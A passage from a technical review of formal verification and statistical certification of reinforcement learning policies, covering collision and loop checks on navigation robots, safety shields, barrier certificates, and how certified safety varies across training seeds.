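If the verifier finds such an input, it returns the input as a counterexample and reports "SAT" (satisfiable). If it proves that no such input exists, it reports "UNSAT" (unsatisfiable). Since $\mathcal Y$ describes bad behaviour, engineers hope for UNSAT. The verifier may also run out of time without determining whether such an input exists.

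*Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (Amir, Corsi and colleagues, 2022) applies this to a Turtlebot, a small wheeled robot that has to reach a target without a map. Its network receives seven laser distance readings, spaced 30° apart, and the direction and distance of the target. The network scores three actions: move 5 cm forward, turn 30° left or turn 30° right. The robot takes the action with the highest score. In the query for forward collisions, $\mathcal X$ contains every input in which the front sensor reads at most 18.5 cm and the other six read at least 20 cm. $\mathcal Y$ contains every output in which "forward" has the highest score. Moving forward is a mistake in all these situations because the robot could turn away.

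### Search, bounds and splitting

Most networks that verifiers can handle are built from ReLU units, which compute $\max(0,z)$, so each unit either passes its input on unchanged (on) or outputs zero (off). Once each unit is fixed as on or off, the whole network is linear, and checking it is a routine linear programming problem. Satisfiability search looks for an on/off pattern that allows a forbidden output. Even the Turtlebot network, with only 32 such units, has about 4.3 billion patterns. Solvers rule out large groups of patterns at once, and the single-step queries of Amir and colleagues usually finished within seconds. In the worst case, however, the work grows exponentially with the number of units. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, note that the problem is NP-hard.

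Bound propagation avoids the search by passing whole ranges of values through the network. For example, a network might have one input $x$ between 0 and 1, two units $h_1=\max(0,x)$ and $h_2=\max(0,1-x)$, and the output $y=h_1+h_2$, with outputs of 1.6 or more forbidden. Each unit can take values from 0 to 1, so the bounds put $y$ between 0 and 2, which doesn't rule out a forbidden output. But $y$ is actually always 1. The bounds are loose because the method treats $h_1$ and $h_2$ as independent, even though they can't both be large.

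The usual remedy is branch-and-bound, which splits the input range and repeats the verification on each part. For $x$ between 0 and 0.5, $h_1$ is at most 0.5 and $h_2$ is at most 1, so $y$ is at most 1.5. The other half gives the same limit. This proves that $y$ stays below 1.6 over the whole range.

The computed range contains every output that the network can produce and usually some that it can't. If the range doesn't overlap the forbidden set, the network is safe on $\mathcal X$. If it lies entirely inside the forbidden set, every input in $\mathcal X$ produces a forbidden output. If it overlaps only partly, the verifier has to split $\mathcal X$ further.

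The output range a verifier computes can be far wider than the true one. *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models using Semi-Formal Verification* (Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli, 2020) describes a network whose output varied by only 0.0091 over the whole input area, while the verifier Neurify computed a width of 11. The paper's own faster method ran the network on 20 sampled points and took the lowest and highest outputs, which gave a width of 0.0063. That is much closer, but it can't support a proof, because a range that is too narrow can miss a violation.

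Newer tools use sloping lines instead of constants as bounds, which preserves some of the relation between units. In the benchmarks that Marzari and colleagues collect, such tools, including α,β-CROWN, handle large numbers of queries better than exact solvers. But the policies in these benchmarks are small, fully connected ReLU networks for tasks such as balancing a pole or landing a simulated spacecraft. Transformers are much harder to verify because their attention isn't made of linear pieces. For networks with memory, a verifier that allows every possible memory state will report counterexamples that no real history could produce.

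Some tools map the whole region of unsafe inputs instead of only reporting whether any exist. On one aircraft collision benchmark, computing the exact map took 6,352 seconds. A bounding method called PREMAP covered 91% of the region in 13 seconds. A sampling method covered about as much in 0.3 seconds, but with a small error and only a probabilistic guarantee.

### One decision or a whole trajectory

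Checking a single decision requires no model of the environment. The result can still matter for entire episodes, because a policy that never makes a certain mistake from any input won't make it at any step. The Turtlebot query isn't quite that broad, since it excludes positions with obstacles close on two sides at once.

Other properties depend on a sequence of states. A car may take several acceptable actions and end up where no action can prevent a crash. To rule this out, the verifier needs the environment's transition function as well as the network. It starts with a set of states, computes bounds on the actions, uses them to bound the next states, and repeats. Any overestimate in one round carries into the next, so the bounds tend to widen with every step. Marzari and colleagues identify scale as the main obstacle, because the number of states to consider grows rapidly when the verifier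 follows whole trajectories. They also note that the field has no standard benchmarks for this kind of verification. In addition, a proof that relies on an inaccurate model of the environment may not hold for the real system.

Amir and colleagues found a way to check some trajectories without a map. Their robot turns by 30°, the same angle that separates its sensors, so after a right turn all but one of the sensors read what a neighbour read before. This let them search for loops in which the robot keeps turning on the spot. If it turns right and then left, it is back where it started, and because the policy is deterministic it will repeat those turns forever. A full circle takes twelve turns, so the query needs twelve linked copies of the network, with 384 units in all. The two-step queries usually took minutes, while the twelve-step ones usually took hours and many hit the twelve-hour limit.

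### The study of 780 navigation policies

Amir and colleagues trained Turtlebot policies with PPO, Reinforce (an early policy gradient method) and DDQN (a variant of deep Q-learning). For each algorithm, they used 52 training seeds and kept five checkpoints per seed (copies of the network from different stages of training), which made 260 models per algorithm and 780 in total. All 780 had a success rate of at least 96% during training, because they discarded the models below that level. They don't report how many they discarded.

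They then used Marabou, a verifier that combines search with bounds, to check each model for three kinds of collision and three kinds of loop. The table gives the number of models with a violation, out of those for which Marabou returned an answer.

| Property | DDQN | Reinforce | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision, obstacle ahead | 248 of 260 | 254 of 260 | 197 of 260 |
| Collision, ahead and to the left | 259 of 260 | 255 of 260 | 196 of 260 |
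| Collision, ahead and to the right | 258 of 260 | 252 of 260 | 207 of 260 |
| Endless right-left turning | 260 of 260 | 145 of 260 | 214 of 259 |
| Endless left circle | 56 of 133 | 5 of 190 | 26 of 224 |
| Endless right circle | 56 of 117 | 120 of 217 | 30 of 228 |

Of the 780 models, 752 had at least one collision violation: all 260 DDQN models, 256 Reinforce models and 236 PPO models. With the loops included, 778 models violated at least one of the six properties. Some violations are unsurprising, since a policy that fails in up to 4% of its training episodes may still collide. The large differences under verification between models with nearly the same success rate are a more useful result.

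Of the 28 models that passed all three collision checks, 24 came from PPO, four from Reinforce and none from DDQN. The two that passed all six checks both came from PPO. Amir and colleagues don't give the seeds of the passing models, so we can't tell exactly how often a PPO run produces a good policy. Each seed contributed five models, so the 24 could come from as few as five of the 52 seeds or as many as 24, which is 10% to 46% of the runs. The two models that passed all six checks could also be from different stages of the same run.

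One of the two policies can move towards an obstacle slightly more than 42 cm ahead, while the other never does so when the obstacle is closer than 88 cm. The second policy keeps a greater distance than necessary and could fail to reach a target near a wall.

A policy that passes a check at one stage of training may fail it at a later stage. Amir and colleagues found cases in which a model could not get stuck in a full circle but a later model from the same run could. There were 21 such cases for DDQN, ten for Reinforce and one for PPO. PPO's clipping may partly explain its lower count.

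A pass in this study also doesn't rule out collisions. To compare the algorithms fairly, Amir and colleagues counted a collision violation only if the score for "forward" beat the others by a set margin, so a model could pass and still drive into an obstacle when "forward" wins by less. For each algorithm, the margin was larger than 75% of the gaps between the best and second-best scores observed in ordinary episodes. The study also checked a deterministic version of the PPO policies that always takes the top-scoring action, although PPO policies normally draw their actions at random.

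In trials on a physical Turtlebot, policies with violations collided or got stuck in loops. Amir and colleagues don't report how many policies they tried or how often each one failed, so the trials show that the counterexamples can correspond to real failures but don't give a failure rate.

A gradient attack takes less computation than Marabou. It starts from one input and repeatedly adjusts it to make the forbidden action score higher. The attack found 1,421 collision violations and Marabou found 2,126. The attack alone would have missed a third of the violations Marabou found, and when it found no violations in a model, it could not prove that there were none.

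### Whether unsafe inputs occur in use

A verifier searches through every combination of sensor readings in the query, including ones that no real room would produce. The input space is continuous, so a single bad input may never come up in use. The size of the unsafe region doesn't show how likely a violation is either, because some inputs are far more common than others. Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli measure the percentage of the input area that violates a property, and they say this is not the probability of a violation in normal use.

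The objection applies only to counterexamples. If no input in a large set leads to a forbidden output, then neither does any input from that set that occurs in practice.

The best evidence on counterexamples comes from Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained more than 250 PPO policies on each of two navigation tasks, changing only the seed between runs. On the simpler task, Particle World, the five best policies reached the target in 91% to 97% of trials. None of the five collided in 100 random trials, but the verifier found unsafe inputs for all of them.

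A separate measurement in the same study found collision rates between 0.21% and 0.62% for these policies, so the unsafe behaviour did occur in use, but rarely. If these are shares of episodes, each policy had a 54% to 81% chance of completing 100 episodes without a collision, so the clean tests are consistent with the later collisions.

A counterexample gives engineers a specific situation to test or guard against, but it can't replace a failure rate. It may become more relevant when the environment changes, as it did for the car policy in CORE-RL.

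Corsi, Amir and colleagues used the unsafe regions to decide when to switch on a shield, a separate program that checks each action against safety rules and replaces it if necessary. Running the shield at every step prevented all collisions in Particle World, but made each episode take 31 to 40 times as long to compute, even though the shield changed only 5% to 11% of the actions. To run it less often, they first divided the inputs into small regions and used Marabou to prove as many of them safe as possible, which took roughly two hours per policy. With the shield running only in the remaining regions, episodes took 13 to 22 times as long as they did without a shield.

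The training seed strongly affected how much a policy needed the shield. On the second task, which resembles the Turtlebot's, the shield was active 1.3% of the time with one seed and 62% with another. These two figures come with a weaker guarantee because the researchers skipped the formal proofs for this task and identified the safe regions by sampling.

### Returns under disturbed observations

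The queries so far concern particular mistakes. Several methods instead give a lower bound on the expected return when an adversary or a faulty sensor can shift the policy's observations by a limited amount. The true state stays the same, but the policy acts on the shifted observation.

*Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation* (Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri, 2023) presents CAROL, a method that follows ranges of values through whole episodes. In one example, the state starts at 1 and the policy copies the observed state as its action. Each step adds the action and zero-mean noise to the state, and the reward is the state plus the action. Without interference, the expected return over two steps is 6. If an adversary can shift each observation by up to 0.5, the first action lies between 0.5 and 1.5. Leaving out the noise, the next state then lies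 between 1.5 and 2.5, and the second action between 1 and 3. Adding up the rewards gives an expected return between 4 and 8, so the policy is guaranteed an expected return of at least 4 against any adversary of this strength.

The transition function is known in that example but not in the robot simulations that Yang and colleagues use, so CAROL learns a model of the environment and widens the ranges by an estimate of the model's error. It also averages the worst-case return over a sample of episodes. The part of the bound that covers the adversary is proven, but the error estimate and the average come from data, so the bound as a whole holds only with high probability.

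ReCePS, a 2024 method by Mu and colleagues, doesn't need a model. The policy acts on observations with bell-shaped noise deliberately added to them. If the noise is wide compared with the adversary's shift, the shifted and unshifted observations have nearly the same distribution, and the expected return can't change much. With noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ and a shift of size $\epsilon$, the greatest possible difference in the probability of any event is

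$$2\Phi\!\left(\frac{\epsilon}{2\sigma}\right)-1$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution of the standard bell curve. Take $\sigma=0.05$ and returns between 0 and 100. A shift of 0.01 can lower the expected return by at most 8 points. For a shift of 0.05 the limit is 38 points, and for 0.2 it is 95, which leaves hardly anything to certify. ReCePS gets somewhat better bounds by also using the distribution of the returns.

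Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, extended this method in September 2026 to a measure that penalizes variable returns:

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log\mathbb E\left[e^{\beta G}\right]\approx \mathbb E[G]+\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}[G],\qquad \beta<0$$

The effect of the shift is again proved, but the performance without the shift is estimated from sampled episodes, with a 99% confidence bound from Hoeffding's inequality. The derivation assumes that the adversary changes only the first observation, so covering a sensor fault that lasts the whole episode would need a further argument. The bound applies to the policy with noise added to its observations, which may perform worse than the original policy.

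On three tasks, Li and colleagues found that moderately risk-averse training usually gave higher certified bounds than ordinary training, while too much risk aversion lowered them again. However, each curve represents one trained policy, so some of the differences between neighbouring levels of risk aversion could come from the training seed. Choosing the level with the best certified bound also requires a correction for selection, because the bounds are computed from samples.

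### Barrier and reach-avoid certificates

Another way to cover whole trajectories is to find a barrier certificate, a function $B$ of the state that is at most 0 at every starting state, is at least 1 at every unsafe state, and never increases from one step to the next. By induction, $B$ stays at or below 0 along every trajectory, so no trajectory can reach an unsafe state, however long it runs. The hard part is finding $B$ and showing that the conditions hold everywhere. Marzari and colleagues point out that when $B$ is itself a neural network, checking it is another verification problem.

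Scenario optimization replaces "everywhere" with a random sample. The engineer writes $B$ as a weighted sum of $d$ fixed functions, draws $N$ independent samples of states and their successors, and solves for weights that satisfy the conditions on all of them. The conditions are linear in the weights, so this is easy. A theorem that Campi and Garatti published in 2008 then limits the risk $V$ that the fitted function breaks the conditions on a new sample:

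$$\Pr\left[V>\varepsilon\right]\le\sum_{i=0}^{d-1}\binom{N}{i}\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i}$$

The right-hand side is the binomial sum behind the Clopper-Pearson bound, with $d-1$ in place of the number of failures. Each adjustable weight increases the number of samples needed by about as much as one failed test episode would. With ten weights, it takes 311 samples to get the risk below 5% at 95% confidence.

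This risk applies to a single state, but a trajectory passes through many. If up to 5% of transitions can break the conditions, adding up the risk over 20 steps gives 100%. Treating each episode as one sample would make the 5% apply to whole episodes. But the fit then succeeds only if all 311 episodes are safe, and simply testing the policy on 311 episodes without a failure would certify a failure rate below 1%. The barrier function may still be useful because it defines a region that the engineer can monitor while the policy is in use. Proving that the conditions also hold between samples requires a known limit on how fast $B$ and the dynamics can change there, and enough samples to cover the space densely.

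When an environment's transitions are random, a certificate has to allow for some chance of failure. *VeRecycle* (Lutz, Spaan and Lukina, 2025) uses reach-avoid certificates, which guarantee that a policy reaches a target without touching an unsafe state with probability at least $\rho$. The certificate is a nonnegative function $C$ that is at most 1 at the start and at least $1/(1-\rho)$ at unsafe states. It falls on average at every step until the trajectory reaches the target or $C$ reaches that threshold, which is about 8.3 for $\rho=0.88$. A gambler who enters an unfavourable game with one euro and can't go into debt has at most a 12% chance of ever holding 8.3 euros, and the same mathematics bounds the chance of reaching an unsafe state.

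Here $C$ is a neural network, and training it on sampled states produces only a candidate certificate. A separate program then divides the whole state space into cells and uses bounds to check the conditions for every state in each cell. It splits the cells where the result is unclear. The finished certificate is therefore a proof about a random system, provided the model of the dynamics and its noise is right.

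VeRecycle also covers cases where the model becomes wrong in a known part of the state space. If $C$ is at least $c\ge1$ throughout that part, the old certificate still guarantees a probability of $1-1/c$ or the original $\rho$, whichever is lower, whatever the new dynamics are. In an example with a robot in a nine-room warehouse, an obstacle in a room off its route lowers the guarantee from 0.88 to 0.70. In the experiments, this calculation took about a thousandth as much computation as certifying again from scratch.

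### Retraining until a proof succeeds

To test VeRecycle, Lutz and colleagues needed policies with certificates. They trained a policy with PPO for each task, then tried to certify a success probability of 0.5. If they could not do so within the allowed number of rounds, they restarted PPO with a new seed, up to ten times. Once a policy passed, they searched for the highest success probability they could certify for it.

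Retraining until a network passes verification does not weaken the proof, because a sound verifier never returns a proof for a network that violates the property, however many networks were tried before it. Bounds from test episodes each have a small chance of being wrong, so testing many policies and keeping the best one makes an error more likely. A bug or rounding error in the verifier could still let a bad policy through, and repeated attempts make this more likely.

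The loop hides how often training works, and Lutz and colleagues don't report how many seeds failed. If half of all training runs gave a certifiable policy, the chance of finding at least one in eleven runs would be 99.95%. If only one run in five did, the chance would still be 91%. A reader who sees only the certified policies can hardly tell whether a fifth, half or nearly all of the runs succeed. An attempt may also fail because the search for a certificate ran out of rounds, even though the policy was good enough, so the share of certified runs depends on both the training algorithm and the certification software.

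A team can estimate how often its training pipeline produces a policy that passes verification if it also counts the seeds that fail. Suppose the team decides in advance to train 50 policies, each with its own seed, and 30 of them pass. Applying the Clopper-Pearson method to training runs instead of episodes then shows, at 95% confidence, that a new run of the same pipeline will pass with a probability of at least about 47%. Readers can't estimate that probability from the 30 proofs unless the team also reports the 20 failures.

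## Experiments that repeat training with different random seeds

The most direct way to measure how much the policies from one training algorithm differ is to run the same code many times, changing only the random seed, and compare the resulting policies. These experiments take a lot of computation because each policy requires a full training run.

### Early evidence, 2017 to 2019

Islam, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2017), in *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control*, trained TRPO ten times with the best settings they had found, then randomly split the runs into two groups of five. On the "half cheetah" task, the average learning curves of the two groups were far apart, and the difference was significant (t-test, p = 0.0016). On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the difference was not significant (p = 0.18). Henderson and colleagues also reported the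 half-cheetah comparison in their better-known paper later that year, with the same test statistics, so the two papers seem to describe the same experiment.

The p-value looks too low, since two random halves of the same set of runs should give a value that low only about once in 600 tries. Either this split was very unlucky or the test overstated the evidence. Even so, two laboratories that each train five times can publish clearly different curves for the same code. Islam and colleagues also mention public codebases that include a tool for finding the best random seed, and anyone who uses such a tool will report an unusually lucky run.

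Two policies can also get different scores because one of them had easier test episodes. *Let's Play Again* (Clary, Foley and colleagues, 2019) separated this effect from real differences between policies. The study trained three algorithms, including PPO, with ten seeds on each of five Atari games, and then tested every trained network on 100 episodes. In some cases all ten networks had nearly the same distribution of scores, so differences between them in a short test would have come mostly from the episodes. In Space Invaders, the scores formed two clusters only when all the networks were combined, which means that the networks themselves differed. In Q\*bert, an older policy gradient method called A2C produced networks that each had two clusters of scores, and the overall average of 2,425 was one of the least common scores.

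### One hundred runs on each of 59 tasks

Tanaka and Mahmood repeated training on a much larger scale in June 2026. They trained PPO and SAC (soft actor-critic, an algorithm that learns from a large store of past experience) 100 times each on 59 simulated control tasks, for a total of 11,800 runs. Each PPO run lasted ten million steps and each SAC run one million. On the 48 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, an episode's return always lies between 0 and 1,000.

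Their measure of spread is the distance between a nearly worst run and a nearly best one, as a share of the possible range:

$$\text{spread}=\frac{q_{95}-q_{5}}{M-m}$$

Here $q_5$ and $q_{95}$ are the 5th and 95th percentiles of performance over the 100 runs, and $M$ and $m$ are the highest and lowest possible returns. The other 11 tasks have no known limits on returns, so Tanaka and Mahmood used the highest and lowest returns they had observed. On a task where a two-legged robot has to stand, PPO's runs ranged from about 200 to 900. If those were the two percentiles, the spread would be 70%.

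They chose percentiles because the standard deviation describes many of these distributions badly. Only about 32% of the distributions were consistent with a normal curve, and the others were lopsided or had two peaks. For example, roughly 30% of PPO runs failed on the pendulum task. If the other 70% scored 800 and the failed runs scored 0, the mean would be 560 and the standard deviation 367. The range "560 ± 367" (193 to 927) would leave out the failed runs, and no run would score near 560.

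Small experiments can miss such failures. If 30% of runs fail, someone who trains five times has a 17% chance of seeing no failures, and it takes nine runs to bring that chance below 5%.

Tanaka and Mahmood also trained TD-MPC and its successor TD-MPC2, which learn a model of the environment and use it to plan a few steps ahead. The table gives the averages on the DeepMind tasks, as percentages of the 1,000-point range.

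| Algorithm | Steps per run | Spread, all of training | Spread, last 100,000 steps | Median run, last 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 10 million | 29.3% | 33.4% | 30% |
| SAC | 1 million | 19.9% | 25.3% | 32% |
| TD-MPC | 500,000 | 12.0% | 10.5% | 49% |
| TD-MPC2 | 500,000 | 18.2% | 17.5% | 50% |

For the main figures, in the third column, Tanaka and Mahmood define the performance of a run as the average return over all its training episodes, including the early ones in which the policy has hardly learned anything. Two runs that end with equally good policies will therefore score differently if one learned later. A certificate concerns the final policy, so these figures need careful interpretation, although the measure is sensible for a robot that has to learn while in use.

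The figures for the last 100,000 steps, or about 100 episodes, are closer to a test of a frozen network, although the network was still training. PPO's spread across runs is larger at the end than over all of training, so its runs don't just reach the same level at different speeds.

The spread figures cover only 21 of the 48 tasks. Tanaka and Mahmood left out every task on which at least one algorithm's 95th-percentile run scored below 200, because runs that all fail look very consistent. When they instead excluded tasks separately for each algorithm, TD-MPC still had the smallest spread (13%) and PPO the largest (28%). However, TD-MPC was not reliable on every task, since its 95th-percentile run scored below 200 on 17 of the 48.

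For comparison, Tanaka and Mahmood trained image classifiers and an object detector 100 times each. They took the largest spread in these supervised experiments, 5%, as a reasonable target for reinforcement learning. The target is only a rough guide because accuracy and return are different kinds of quantity, but none of the four algorithms comes near it on average.

### Reducing the spread

Tanaka and Mahmood tested layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside each layer of a network to a standard size, and a second technique that rescales only the output of the next-to-last layer. For PPO, the changes either narrowed the spread with little loss in performance or raised the typical score, and combining them worked particularly well. For SAC, the spread generally stayed the same or grew. All other settings remained at their defaults, so SAC might respond differently after retuning.

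A smaller spread between runs is not always an improvement, because the spread shrinks when every run fails too. Tanaka and Mahmood therefore also compared median performance before and after each change.

A better algorithm can be almost as unpredictable as the one it replaces. On five Atari games, with 100 runs per game, DQN (deep Q-learning) had an average spread of 17%, and its improved version, Rainbow, had 14%. Rainbow's 5th-percentile run averaged 49% of the range, while DQN's 95th-percentile run averaged 28%. Someone comparing one run of each would almost always choose Rainbow, but still wouldn't know how good the next Rainbow policy will be.

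### What a few runs say about the next one

Published learning curves often show the average of several runs with a shaded band for the standard error or a confidence interval. The band shows how precisely the researchers have estimated the average. With enough runs it shrinks toward zero even if 30% of the policies are useless, so a thin band doesn't mean that the runs agree.

The percentile measure describes only the runs already made. It has no confidence level, and Tanaka and Mahmood acknowledge that its accuracy depends on the number of runs. They also discuss tolerance intervals, which widen when there are few runs, but decide against them as harder to interpret. However, that widening is necessary for a guarantee about future runs.

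A one-sided version takes a single line of algebra, the same as for test episodes without a failure. If a fraction $q$ of all runs would do worse than some level, the chance that $n$ runs all stay above that level is $(1-q)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest share of future runs that could be worse than the worst one seen so far, at 95% confidence:

| Training runs | Future runs that may do worse than the worst one seen |
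|---|---|
| 5 | up to 45% |
| 10 | up to 26% |
| 20 | up to 14% |
| 59 | up to 5% |
| 100 | up to 3% |

Good results from five seeds don't rule out that almost half of all training runs would do worse than the worst of those five.

When some training runs fail, the Clopper-Pearson bound applies to them as it does to failed episodes. If exactly 30 of the 100 pendulum runs failed, the 95% confidence upper bound on the failure rate of training is about 38%, so new runs of that code on that task would succeed at least about 62% of the time.

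### How many runs and how many episodes

The formula for the variance of an overall average, given earlier without proof, follows from splitting each score into parts. Write the return of episode $j$ of the policy from run $i$ as

$$X_{ij}=\mu+A_i+E_{ij}$$

where $\mu$ is the average over all policies that the code could produce, $A_i$ is the amount by which policy $i$ is truly better or worse than that, and $E_{ij}$ is the luck of the episode. With $n$ runs and $m$ episodes per run, the overall average is

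$$\bar X=\mu+\frac1n\sum_{i}A_i+\frac1{nm}\sum_{i,j}E_{ij}$$

The parts are independent, so their variances add. The average of $n$ independent policy effects has variance $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}/n$, and the average of $nm$ independent episode effects has variance $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}/(nm)$. All the episodes of one policy share the same $A_i$, so running more episodes per policy doesn't reduce the variance it contributes.

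Suppose the standard deviation between policies is 100 points and the standard deviation between episodes of one policy is 200. One team trains five policies and tests each for 1,000 episodes. Its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{100^2}{5}+\frac{200^2}{5{,}000}}=\sqrt{2{,}000+8}\approx 45$$

Another team trains ten policies and tests each for only ten episodes:

$$\sqrt{\frac{100^2}{10}+\frac{200^2}{100}}=\sqrt{1{,}000+400}\approx 37$$

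The team that ran 100 test episodes estimates the algorithm's average performance more precisely than the team that ran 5,000, because the second team trained only five policies. Even with unlimited testing, its standard error would be almost 45.

Training usually costs far more than testing, so a team has to weigh one against the other. If a training run costs as much as $c$ test episodes, the best number of test episodes per policy for a fixed budget is

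$$m=\frac{\sigma_{\text{within}}}{\sigma_{\text{between}}}\sqrt{c}$$

A PPO run of ten million steps uses as many simulator steps as 10,000 episodes of 1,000 steps. With the standard deviations above, and ignoring the computation for network updates, the best number of evaluation episodes per trained policy is 200. Any further simulator steps are better used for another training run. This holds only if the aim is to estimate the algorithm's average performance. Certifying any one policy may well take thousands of episodes, as it did for the TRPO-Lagrangian car in CORE-RL.

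### Why pooled episodes give false precision

For the team with five policies, the correct standard error is 45, because returns from the same policy are not independent results for the algorithm. If the team treated all 5,000 returns as independent, it would divide their standard deviation, about 220, by the square root of 5,000 and get a standard error of 3.1. It would then report a 95% interval of about ±6 points. If the policies' performances follow a bell curve, such an interval contains the algorithm's true average only about 11% of the time.

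Testing the same policies for more episodes makes the interval less reliable, because it keeps shrinking while the error stays the same. The other team's pooled interval, from ten policies with ten episodes each, would contain the true value about 75% of the time. 5,000 episodes from five policies provide about as much evidence about the algorithm as 25 episodes that each come from a separately trained policy.

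To avoid the error, the team should average the episodes of each policy and calculate the standard error from the five averages. These averages still vary partly because of luck in the test episodes, so to measure how much the policies themselves differ, the team has to subtract $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}/m$ from the variance of the averages. With ten episodes per policy, the averages would have a variance of about 14,000, of which 4,000 comes from the episodes and 10,000 from differences between the policies.

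Pooling is most dangerous with rare failures. If one training run in five produces a policy that fails in half its episodes, and the other runs produce policies that never fail, the average failure rate over training runs is 10%. Suppose a team trains five policies and tests each for 200 episodes. There is a 33% chance that all five are policies that never fail, in which case the team sees 1,000 episodes without a failure. The zero-failure formula then gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate at 95% confidence. This bound is correct for the five policies tested, but the average failure rate of policies produced by the training code is more than 30 times higher.

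### Safety measurements across seeds

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, tried to improve PPO-Lagrangian on the MetaDrive driving simulator. They added a small reward whenever a pretrained image model classified the scene as matching a description of good driving. They call an episode a catastrophe if its cost exceeds four times the limit. In the hardest setting, with ten training seeds per method and 50 test episodes per policy, the catastrophe rate was 31.6% with ordinary PPO-Lagrangian and 19.4% with their method.

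Tetteh and Fleming resampled whole training runs to calculate their confidence interval, a drop of 3.2 to 21.8 points. If they had treated each method's 500 episodes as independent, the interval would have been about 7 to 17.5 points, little more than half as wide.

Tetteh and Fleming then trained a second set of policies with the same configuration, which was more informative than calculating an interval. The catastrophe rates of the two sets differed by 7.5 points in the easy setting, 6.8 in the medium one and 8.2 in the hard one. On the four seeds that both sets shared in the hard setting, the difference was 11.5 points, nearly as large as the improvement they were trying to measure. They conclude that they can detect the direction of the effect but can only estimate its size imprecisely. A certificate for one of these policies may therefore not hold for a replacement trained with the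 same code.

### Certificates across seeds

To find out how much a certificate depends on the random seed, researchers have to recalculate the certified value for each seed. Comparing catastrophe rates isn't enough, because those are measured rather than certified.

*Factored Diffusion Policies* (Mitra, Yuceel and colleagues, May 2026) tests a policy for a simulated racing drone with ten random seeds. The policy is a diffusion network, which turns random noise into a flight path in 50 small steps. It learned from demonstrations rather than by reinforcement learning. The seeds set the starting noise, and the network was not retrained between runs.

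The certificate guarantees that the drone stays inside a tube around its intended path. The tube's radius grows almost in proportion to a sensitivity constant $C$, which limits how much small errors in the network's output can add up over the 50 steps. Each task combined a race track with a gate size, and the drone trained on 14 tasks, with six held out for testing. Averaged over seeds and tasks, $C$ was about 7 on the training tasks and about 31 on the held-out ones. Mitra and colleagues describe the certificate as robust to the seed on the training tasks but fragile on the held-out ones, where $C$ reached the hundreds for some seeds.

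The reported numbers are good evidence that the certificate is looser on held-out combinations, but weaker evidence that it is also more erratic. It was hardly stable even on trained combinations, where the standard deviation over the ten seeds was between 40% and 107% of the average. On two held-out combinations, the reported standard deviations are 5.2 and 3.6 times the average, which must be wrong because ten positive numbers can't have a standard deviation of more than about 3.2 times their average. On the other four, the standard deviation was between 43% and 142% of the average, not very different from the range on trained combinations.

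The certificate was too loose to guarantee a safe flight. The tube's smallest rigorous radius was about 2.5 metres, but the drone had to pass within one metre of a gate's centre at the widest gates and within 30 centimetres at the narrowest. Mitra and colleagues therefore use the tube as a diagnostic rather than a guarantee. In simulation, the drone passed 26 of 30 gates on the held-out combinations.

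The formal verification studies described earlier varied the training seed. Policies with nearly equal success rates differed in whether they passed the collision checks, and the need for a shield varied widely from seed to seed. A small spread in return therefore does not guarantee similar certificates. A policy can earn the usual return and still act unsafely in a region of inputs where policies trained with other seeds act safely.

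### When the same seed gives a different policy

A seed fixes the random numbers that a program draws, but not the rounding errors on a GPU. The GPU splits long sums among thousands of parallel threads and may combine the partial sums in whatever order they finish, and the order affects the rounding. For example, in the 32-bit numbers that neural networks commonly use, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000, so (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. The errors are normally much smaller, but they were enough to make training runs diverge in the Breakout experiments by Nagarajan and colleagues.

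A different graphics card or a new software version can also change the order. Mitra and colleagues warn that such differences can alter individual flights of their drone even with every seed fixed. A second member of the team repeated the central experiments on another machine and reached the same findings. For most scientific purposes, reproducing the findings matters more than reproducing exact results, but it does not recover the particular policy that someone has certified.

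Timing also causes differences between runs. Many robot simulators run as a separate program that exchanges messages with the policy. If the computer is briefly busy, an action arrives a few simulation steps late, and the robot ends up in a slightly different place. MetaDrive can also redraw the traffic at every reset, regardless of the scenario seed. That alone could make two runs with the same training seed diverge, and it may have contributed to the 11.5-point difference that Tetteh and Fleming found on shared seeds.

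Haridevan and colleagues removed the timing problem in GzDRL by running the policy and the simulator in lockstep within one program. Over 100 repetitions from the same starting state, the drone's path was effectively identical every time. With the usual message-based connection, the paths drifted further and further apart.

In the PPO experiment by Haridevan and colleagues, a drone had to hover. The five runs with the same seed all reached a return of 18.43, while the five with different seeds averaged 18.08, with a standard deviation of 1.27. The researchers used the same hardware throughout, and they guarantee identical transitions for measured states such as position and speed but not for camera images. Runs with the same seed might therefore not match exactly on a different machine or with a policy that uses camera images.

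The five identical runs would look precise in a results table, as "18.43 ± 0.00 over five runs", but they amount to a single observation. Exact repetition also makes it easier to mislead, because a team can try many seeds and publish only the best one, and anyone who repeats that run will confirm the result. If the policies' true performances are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 100 points, the best of ten seeds will on average be about 154 points better than the average run.

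Deterministic training is still useful for certification. An engineer can change one line of code, keep the seed, and know that any difference in the policy comes from that line, although the effect may differ with another seed. An inspector can rerun the training to check that the published code produces the deployed network. Without a deterministic set-up, the same code and seed can produce different policies, so the certificate has to refer to the saved file of weights. If someone loses that file and trains again with the same seed, the new policy needs its own certificate.

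## Theoretical guarantees for new tasks and new training runs

Test episodes can only come from existing policies in environments that someone has set up. A guarantee about a task nobody has tried, or a policy that has not been trained yet, requires the further assumption that the new case comes from the same random source as the tested cases. Under that assumption, a tester can apply binomial formulas twice, first to the episodes of each tested case and then to the cases themselves.

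### From sampled tasks to an unseen one

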